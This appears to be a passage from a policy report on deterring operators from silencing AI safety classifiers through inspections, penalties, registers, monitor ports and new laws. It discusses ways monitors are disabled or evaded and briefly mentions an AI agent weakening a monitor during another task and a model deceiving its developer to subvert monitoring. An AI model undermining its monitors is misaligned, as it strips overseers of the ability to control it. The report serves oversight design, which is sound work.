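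In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in which the regulator divides firms into an ordinary group and a target group, which it inspects more often and fines more heavily. A firm that fails an inspection goes into the target group and can leave only after passing one. Firms in the target group therefore have two reasons to comply, avoiding the fine and gaining a chance to return to the ordinary group.

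*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) gives formulas for the cheapest version of this scheme. The table applies them to companies that gain $10,000 a month by tampering and lose $110,000, including the forfeited gain, if caught while in the target group. It assumes that inspections always detect tampering and that companies discount the future by 10 percent a year.

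| Share of the time that companies comply | Monthly inspections per 100 deployments, untargeted | Targeting past offenders | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | 3.4 | 25% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 10% |
| 95% | 8.6 | 8.4 | 2% |
| 100% | 9.1 | 9.1 | None |

The saving disappears at full compliance because the target group is no threat to a company that never tampers, so the ordinary inspections and fines must be enough by themselves to keep every company in the ordinary group honest. Friesen also found that a regulator could save more by moving companies into the target group at random, but this becomes unworkable when the regulator wants nearly all of them to comply.

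In both versions, companies in the ordinary group tamper freely, which no regulator could accept for a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons.

Targeting seems to work better in practice than this model suggests, partly because firms dislike being in the target group. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) studied American air pollution rules, under which repeat offenders become "high priority violators". One Texas oil refinery got this status in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. Regulators doubled its fine for another release the next year, and it lost the status in 2013 after investing in pollution control and better monitoring equipment. From such records, Blundell and colleagues estimated that without escalating penalties, pollution damage would be 164 percent higher for the same total fines. An earlier version of the paper (Blundell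 and colleagues, 2018) estimated that regulators would also need 120 percent more inspections, and that the status alone was as bad for the average plant as a fine of $10,900 a quarter. These figures come from simulating an untried policy, but the model uses over 2 million quarterly plant records.

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's scheme in a laboratory and found that compliance responded less sharply than the theory predicts (*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, 2006).

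Regulators can target inspections by expected benefit as well as by past offences. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) once chose some workplaces for inspection at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used that random selection to measure the effect of inspections. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most. For AI, that would mean starting with the servers that run the most dangerous models, even if their operators have clean records.

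### Most honest operators would never be flagged, but many flags would be wrong

A verifier could also screen every deployment automatically, for example by looking for missing heartbeats or failed attestation, and visit only those that look suspicious. Suppose that 2 percent of 10,000 deployments have a silenced monitor, and that the screening flags 90 percent of these and 1 percent of the honest ones:

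| | Deployments | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 200 | 180 |
| Honest | 9,800 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 278 |

Only 180 of the 278 flags are right, or 65 percent. A verifier that fined everyone it flagged would punish 98 innocent companies. It would also weaken deterrence slightly, because complying would no longer guarantee safety. If honest companies have a chance *e* of paying the penalty anyway, the chance of punishment that deters tampering rises to

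(*g* + *eF*) / (*g* + *F*) = (10,000 + 0.01 × 100,000) / 110,000 = 10%

The verifier therefore needs a second, closer inspection before any penalty, as when California sends drivers with suspicious data to its Referee. If that inspection confirms 95 percent of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the false alarms, the verifier penalises 171 guilty companies and about one innocent one. This works only if the second inspection looks at different evidence. If unusual but legitimate hardware caused the first flag, repeating the same test will produce the same mistake.

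As deterrence reduces tampering, a larger share of flags will be wrong. If only 0.2 percent of deployments had silenced monitors, the same screening would flag 18 of them and about 100 that hadn't been tampered with, so 85 percent of the flags would be wrong. A company shouldn't lose its licence, or even its reputation, because of a flag alone.

Even with the second step, this arrangement needs only 278 close inspections and catches 85.5 percent of tampering. At that rate, a company would have to gain about $590,000 from tampering to justify risking a $100,000 loss. The verifier should still inspect some unflagged deployments at random, because a company that has learned to avoid the flags would otherwise never be inspected.

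### Does certainty deter more than severity?

Tampering stops being worthwhile when *q*(*g* + *F*) exceeds *g*, so raising the chance of detection by a tenth helps only slightly more than raising the penalty by a tenth. This deterrence condition gives only weak support to what criminologists often say, that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. Any larger difference has to come from how people perceive and respond to the two.

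Tax evasion is probably the closest comparison, because it involves deliberate concealment. *40 Years of Tax Evasion Games* (Alm and Malézieux, 2020) combined data on 16,467 people from 70 papers on laboratory experiments. More frequent audits and higher fines both made people more likely to declare all their income, and each worked better when the other was high. An earlier review cited in the paper found that audits increased compliance in about 80 percent of such experiments and fines in 70 percent, so audits did not clearly outperform fines. Outside the laboratory, *Nudging for Tax Compliance* pooled 45 trials of messages to taxpayers. Messages that stressed audits and penalties raised compliance by only 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than other messages.

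People also have to know how likely they are to be caught. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) ran an experiment with 675 participants, some of whom could take money meant for charity and were told the penalty but not the chance of detection. Enforcers who deliberately chose high penalties also tended to choose more monitoring, but the potential thieves guessed about the same chance of detection whatever the penalty. A regulator that raises its fines but keeps its inspection rate secret may therefore deter less tampering than it hopes.

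An inspection can make people worry less about being inspected again. *Tax compliance after an audit* (2022) found that after a random audit, people thought another was less likely. When their own reporting affected the chance of an audit, they learned to comply more. When a company passes an inspection, the verifier should tell it that day that its chance of being inspected next month hasn't changed.

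Workplace studies suggest that detection without a penalty achieves little. A review by the Institute for Work and Health, reported by Claims Journal (2015), found strong evidence that citations with penalties reduce injuries, but mixed evidence for the general threat of an inspection. The economist Wayne Gray told Safety+Health, in *OSHA enforcement*, that injuries fell significantly after inspections with a penalty, but not in the same way after those without one. This may be partly because inspectors penalise the workplaces with the most to fix.

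Inspections seem to help overall. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, pooled studies from Europe and North America and found that inspected workplaces had a 25 percent lower risk of injury and a 32 percent lower risk of breaking safety rules, though the margin of error for the second figure just included no effect. Most of these studies weren't randomised, but Johnson and colleagues examined OSHA inspections that were assigned at random, and those also reduced injuries.

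The evidence favours visible, frequent inspections backed by penalties that operators actually pay. It doesn't justify relying on the certainty of detection alone, and none of it concerns AI. A missing guard rail in a factory is often the result of carelessness, and it is harder to hide than a disabled classifier, which an administrator can simply restart.

### When no fine is large enough

The calculation assumes that the operator can pay. A start-up with $5,000 in the bank can't lose $100,000, so for a gain of $10,000 its threshold is 10,000 / 15,000, or 67 percent. If inspections catch half of tampering, the verifier would have to inspect 133 percent of such companies, which is impossible. In a similar case, the US government cut a defeat-device seller's penalty to what the firm could afford.

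One remedy is to make operators deposit the $100,000 before they receive the model. Another is to punish tampering with prison or a ban from the industry, which can deter a person with no money but not a gang that nobody can find. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) treats the choice between fines and imprisonment as one of the basic questions of enforcement.

The person who gains from tampering may not bear the penalty. An administrator who stops the classifier gets fewer complaints from colleagues, while the company's shareholders pay the fine. Companies can shift some of the risk to staff by disciplining them, but an AI agent that weakens a monitor while doing another task may not respond to penalties.

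States are even harder to deter, because a foreign government can refuse to let inspectors in and no court can reliably collect a fine from it. Its gain may also be a military advantage that it wouldn't trade for any amount of money. Detection still matters, because other governments can respond with sanctions or by withholding chips and models. The size of *F* then depends on their willingness to act.

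Finally, the condition compares the operator's gain with the operator's loss, and leaves out everyone else's. Suppose each silenced monitor had a one-in-a-million chance per year of contributing to an attack that killed 100,000 people. With 200 silenced monitors, the expected toll would be

200 × 0.000001 × 100,000 = 20 deaths a year

Halving the number of silenced monitors would still leave 10. No company could compensate the victims of such an attack, and a fine wouldn't undo the deaths. For models with capabilities like these, the verifier needs hardware that keeps the model from running without its classifier, and inspections to check that the hardware is intact.

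## What would an inspection regime for AI monitors need that current law lacks?

Inspectors can penalise the company for silencing its classifier only if some rule forbids it, and hardly any rule does. The nearest candidate is the European Union's AI Act, most of whose detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it has one of a list of sensitive uses, such as sorting job applicants. The Act calls the company in the running example a "deployer". Five of its articles bear on monitors:

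| Article | Who must act | Duty | Does it stop the company silencing a monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | No, the ability to log is enough |
| 15 | Developer | Make the system resist unauthorised third parties | No, the company is authorised |
| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs under its control | No, the logs are on the company's server |
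| 25 | Anyone who substantially modifies the system | Take over the developer's duties | Indirectly |
| 26 | Company | Follow the instructions and keep the logs under its control | Only if the instructions cover the monitor |

The closest existing duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires a company to keep the logs its system generates for at least six months. A company that turns logging off has no logs to keep, so it would breach only the duty to follow the developer's instructions, and only if they require logging to stay on. A developer can therefore give a monitor legal protection by stating in the instructions that it must stay on.

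Article 25 is a stronger obstacle, because a company that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system needs a new assessment, as if it had built the system itself. The Act, as marked up in law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the developer's original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Removing a safeguard that the assessment relied on would probably qualify. So the Act doesn't forbid silencing a monitor as such, but it makes this hard to do lawfully on a high-risk system.

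But most business uses aren't high-risk. If the company's staff use the model to write reports and code, none of these five articles applies, even if the classifier is meant to block help with biological weapons. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models apply to developers. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes and people who use AI privately.

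The high-risk duties don't apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The main reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same design. A private company could install a hiring system in 2029 and owe none of these duties if the first copy went on sale in 2027. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

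A ban on using AI to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, took effect on December 2, 2026. According to the regulation's preamble, it covers deployers who circumvent a system's safeguards for that purpose. But an operator who removes the safeguards and then makes only landscapes doesn't violate the ban, because it applies to what the operator makes.

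### American laws on developers and chips

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents, as EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* explains. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, but not a customer stopping the monitor. New York's RAISE Act, described in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), also binds large developers. Illinois's SB 315 does too, and will require them to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could ask a developer how it checks its customers' monitors, but these laws don't give the auditor access to the customer's premises.

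The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported AI chips to be able to verify their location and would require licensed exporters to report any chip that someone had diverted or tampered with (PolicyRisk, *Chip Security Act*). A House committee approved a version by voice vote in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In mid-July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the proposal was likely to go into the Senate's annual defence bill.

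The bill targets chip smuggling, so a chip in an authorized location would satisfy it even if the classifier beside it were switched off. It also wouldn't cover a server that an American company buys and keeps in the United States. Its main value for monitors would be indirect, because a regulator could use chips that verify their location to track deployments.

### Printers and phones with built-in blocking

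Lawmakers have gone further with 3D printers, which people can use to make untraceable guns. Under California's AB 2047, a program inside the printer would check each design file, and the printer wouldn't start until the program had approved the file. This is very close to how a fail-closed classifier works on a server.

The June 2026 version would have made it a misdemeanour to "disable, deactivate, uninstall, or otherwise circumvent" the blocker with intent to manufacture firearms, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee (2026). Tom's Hardware reported in *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* that parallel bills in New York, Washington and Colorado didn't go this far. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the ban would effectively criminalise third-party open-source printer software. That seems exaggerated for the June wording, which covered only owners who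 meant to make guns. But the opposition was unusually broad, including the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, the American Civil Liberties Union's California branch and the Democratic Socialists of San Diego.

Legislators removed the crime from the bill during the summer, as the drafts in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show. In August they also removed a $25,000 civil penalty and the planned list of approved printers, according to Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026). Fabbaloo, a 3D printing news site, doubts that any blocker could work, because a program can't distinguish a gun barrel from a tube.

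California's AB 2047, signed by the governor on September 26, binds only makers and sellers of 3D printers, and it may never take effect (text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047*, 2026). Its ban on selling printers without gun-blocking technology depends on ASTM International, a private standards body, publishing a standard that shows such blocking is feasible. California's Department of Justice would then have two years to write rules, and the ban would begin a year after that. If ASTM published its standard in mid-2029, the ban could start as late as 2032. If ASTM has published nothing by July 1, 2029, the department can stop looking for a standard. An owner who disables the blocking technology doesn't violate this law, although making a gun on a 3D printer without a licence was already a crime in California.

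New York's law also depends on feasibility. Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* sets up a working group to recommend standards, including safeguards against circumvention, and requires no rules if the group decides blocking isn't feasible. The requirements would take effect by around May 2029 if every step met its deadline, under the timetable in Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility*.

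British ministers spent three months asking Apple and Google to make it impossible for children to take, send or view nude images on their devices. In September 2026, the ministers decided the companies' offers fell short and promised to legislate, according to the UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*. The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images* reports that child safety groups support the plan, while privacy experts warn that it means scanning on the device. The duty would fall on the two companies, so the filter's effectiveness would depend on how well they could stop a determined teenager from removing it.

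All three governments chose to regulate a few manufacturers instead of millions of owners. That is sensible for phones and printers, whose owners are mostly private individuals. It is less suitable for a company with its own server, because the company has lawyers and far more control over its machine than most people have over their phones.

### Licences and copyright law as substitutes

If no law specifically bans turning off the classifier, the developer's licence can require it to stay on, allow inspections and set a penalty for breaches. But a contract binds only the parties who sign it, so it doesn't bind a thief, and a regulator generally can't enforce it. The developer may also be reluctant to punish a customer that pays it several million dollars a year. A legislature could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring developers to report serious breaches.

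American copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks offers some further protection. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit considered software that played World of Warcraft automatically while evading Warden, a monitor that the game's maker ran on players' computers. The court held that selling the software was unlawful because Warden controlled access to the live game world. But it found that Warden didn't protect the game files on a player's hard drive, since the player could open them without encountering Warden.

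On this reasoning, a classifier doesn't protect a readable copy of the model on the company's disk. An encrypted model that unlocks only while the classifier is running has a much better claim to legal protection, if copyright covers model weights, which is unsettled. Encryption that makes a monitor hard to bypass would therefore also improve its legal position.

The court also held that players who used the software had broken their contracts but had not infringed copyright. A company that stopped its classifier in breach of a licence might similarly face only a contract claim. Laws against hacking are even less useful, because they punish unauthorised access and the company's administrators are authorised to use its server.

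### Testing the wording of a ban

A legislature that wanted to forbid silencing directly would have to describe it in words that still work in ten years. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* examines laws on new technology that failed because they relied on a proxy, an easily defined term that stands in for the law's real aim. A speed limit of 55 is a proxy for safe driving. The aim of a ban on silencing is roughly that nobody should run a dangerous model without working protection. The table tests four possible wordings against that aim, starting with California's abandoned clause applied to AI:

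| It would be illegal to... | Silencing it would miss | Innocent conduct it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Disable or circumvent an installed monitor | Deleting the log, never installing a monitor | Repairs, replacing a classifier with a better one |
| Do so in order to get dangerous answers | A manager who is tired of false alarms | Very little |
| Run the model for over 24 hours without its monitor | Switching the monitor off for 23 hours a day | A hospital waiting for a spare part |
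| Knowingly run a listed model while its monitor isn't working | Dangerous models that aren't on the list | Repairs and emergencies, unless the law exempts them |

The second wording, like California's June draft, requires a bad purpose. This protects repairers and researchers, but it also excuses any company that silences a classifier for convenience, which is probably the more common motive. The third wording has a loophole like the one in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which forbade placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union planned to get around this ban with missiles that would follow an orbital path but come down before completing a full orbit.

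The fourth is the best of these because it applies to running the model, no matter how the monitor came to be off. It also clearly requires the company to keep the monitor working, which would avoid a dispute like the one over "required to be maintained" in the diesel cases. But "monitor" and "listed model" are still proxies, and either could fail.

A 1992 law on digital music recording shows why a statute should not define a monitor too narrowly. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common, so it imposed royalties on equipment that made digital copies of music. But the law's definition of a digital music recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When a record industry group sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a court held that the law didn't apply, and the law became irrelevant. A statute that defined a monitor as "a separate classifier that reads each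 request" would fail to cover a monitor that checks the model's internal activity for signs of danger. A definition based on the monitor's purpose, like the one in the railway rule, would cover both kinds.

A list of models based on the computing power used in training would also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. Listing models by what they can do in tests, and reviewing the list at least once a year, would be better. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* also recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, so that courts have some guidance when the technology changes.

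Broad wording is harder to comply with, just as "drive safely" is harder to obey than a speed limit. The company needs to know whether a monitor with its chosen blocking threshold counts as working. The statute could leave that decision to a regulator, which would publish the approved classifier versions and settings, much as California checks engine software against a list of correct numbers.

A separate ban on tools for silencing monitors would need careful drafting. When Congress banned devices for breaking copy protection in 1998, one of the law's architects said it targeted "black boxes", physical gadgets with almost no legitimate use. Those gadgets never appeared, and courts applied the ban to free software and even to web links to it. California's printer law is a useful model for an exemption because it protects people who distribute gun designs solely to develop or test blocking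 technology.

### A register and a port

Even a well-drafted ban would need a system for finding violations. A state can inspect a car only if it knows the car exists. The EU is setting up a database of high-risk AI systems, and public authorities are barred from using a system that should be in it but isn't. The database mostly records products, though, somewhat like a list of car models, so an inspector couldn't use it to find out which companies have installed a given system or where.

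An AI register would list each deployment of a sufficiently dangerous model, with the operator's name, the server's location and the identity of the chip that signs its attestation reports. Developers already know most of this about their paying customers. But a thief or a hostile government could use the register to find the most dangerous models. To limit this risk, developers could give each deployment a random number and keep the names themselves. The regulator would see only the numbers, pick some at random and ask the developers which operators they refer to. The regulator would still need to audit the developers, because a developer could leave out a favoured customer.

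Inspectors also need a standard way to read the monitor. Cars have a shared port, so the same reader works on a Honda and a Ford. The equivalent on a server would be a read-only connection that reports the open incidents, the readiness of each part, the latest log hash and a fresh attestation report. Any auditor could then check any developer's monitor in a few minutes.

California's Air Resources Board adopted its requirements for on-board diagnostics in 1989 and gave carmakers until the 1996 model year to comply fully. Recent laws have left more of the technical detail to standards bodies, with poor results so far. Late standards helped delay the EU's duties for high-risk AI, and California's printer law is waiting for a standard that nobody is required to write. A law on AI monitors should name a public body that must publish a basic standard by a set date if the industry hasn't.

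A common port would also give cheats a single target, as the car port did for the simulators sold to inspection stations. Unlike the car port, an AI port could require digitally signed answers from the start. Developers may object that a single standard would freeze a young technology, so the standard should cover only the format of the report and leave them free to change how the monitor works.

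### A permit that lapses, and surprise visits

An inspection regime for AI monitors would need regular tests of each installed copy and a way for outsiders to see when a company's permit has expired. Car registration provides both, because a car that fails inspection can't renew and police can see an expired plate from across the road. The EU's approach is closer to approving a car's design, because it assesses a high-risk AI system before sale but provides neither safeguard afterward.

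An AI permit would therefore have to be enforced by technical means. The expiring permission described earlier could serve as the permit if the law forbade developers to renew it for a server that had failed inspection. This would reach licensees whose copies of the model are encrypted. In the United States, however, a state that required a permit to run software would invite a free speech challenge, since courts have treated computer code as expression. The 1998 copyright law survived a similar challenge, so a narrow rule for the most dangerous models might too, but a permit for AI in general probably wouldn't.

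Finally, current law lacks independent checks that the operator doesn't expect, like California's roadside tests. For a server, these would mean unannounced visits and canary tests sent from accounts that look ordinary. European deployers of high-risk systems will have to cooperate with the authorities once their duties apply, and the revised Act provides for on-site inspections by the EU's AI Office. But most companies that use someone else's model remain under national authorities, whose experience and budgets vary.

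American inspectors face a further obstacle because a server is on private property. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, but that they can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that they chose the business under a neutral plan. A random draw from a register would fit that description well. Inspectors also shouldn't depend for business on the companies they inspect. That dependence has been a persistent weakness of California's private inspection stations. A regulator could assign auditors at random and pay them from a fee on every deployment.

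### Operators whom nobody can find

None of these institutions would reach a person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. That person hasn't signed a licence for a monitored model and doesn't need a key. A law could require them to register and install a monitor, but only conscientious operators would comply. Like a truck that never leaves its owner's farm, the model would go uninspected, but the instructions it produces can harm people elsewhere.

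Some of these operators rent their computers, and a law could make cloud companies verify their customers' identities and ask large customers what they are running. This would catch careless operators and some criminals, but not those who own their hardware. Governments could also ask developers not to release the weights of models with certain dangerous capabilities. That would be more effective than any inspection, but it wouldn't remove copies already downloaded, and every country with a capable developer would have to agree.

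Inspections could also push some licensees towards open-weight models. Suppose that 10 percent of licensees silence their monitors and that inspections reduce this to 2 percent, but that a share *m* of all licensees switch to an open-weight model without a monitor. The number of unmonitored deployments falls only if

2% + *m* < 10%, or *m* < 8%

If more than 8 percent switched to open-weight models, the inspections would leave more operators without a monitor than before. The outcome could still be safer if those models were much less capable of helping with weapons. Most companies want support and a supplier they can hold responsible, so 8 percent seems high for a regime that takes them a few hours a year. That much switching would be much more likely if the regime often stopped their servers by mistake. Regulators should therefore begin with the few models that have seriously dangerous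 capabilities open-weight models can't yet match, and exempt the rest.
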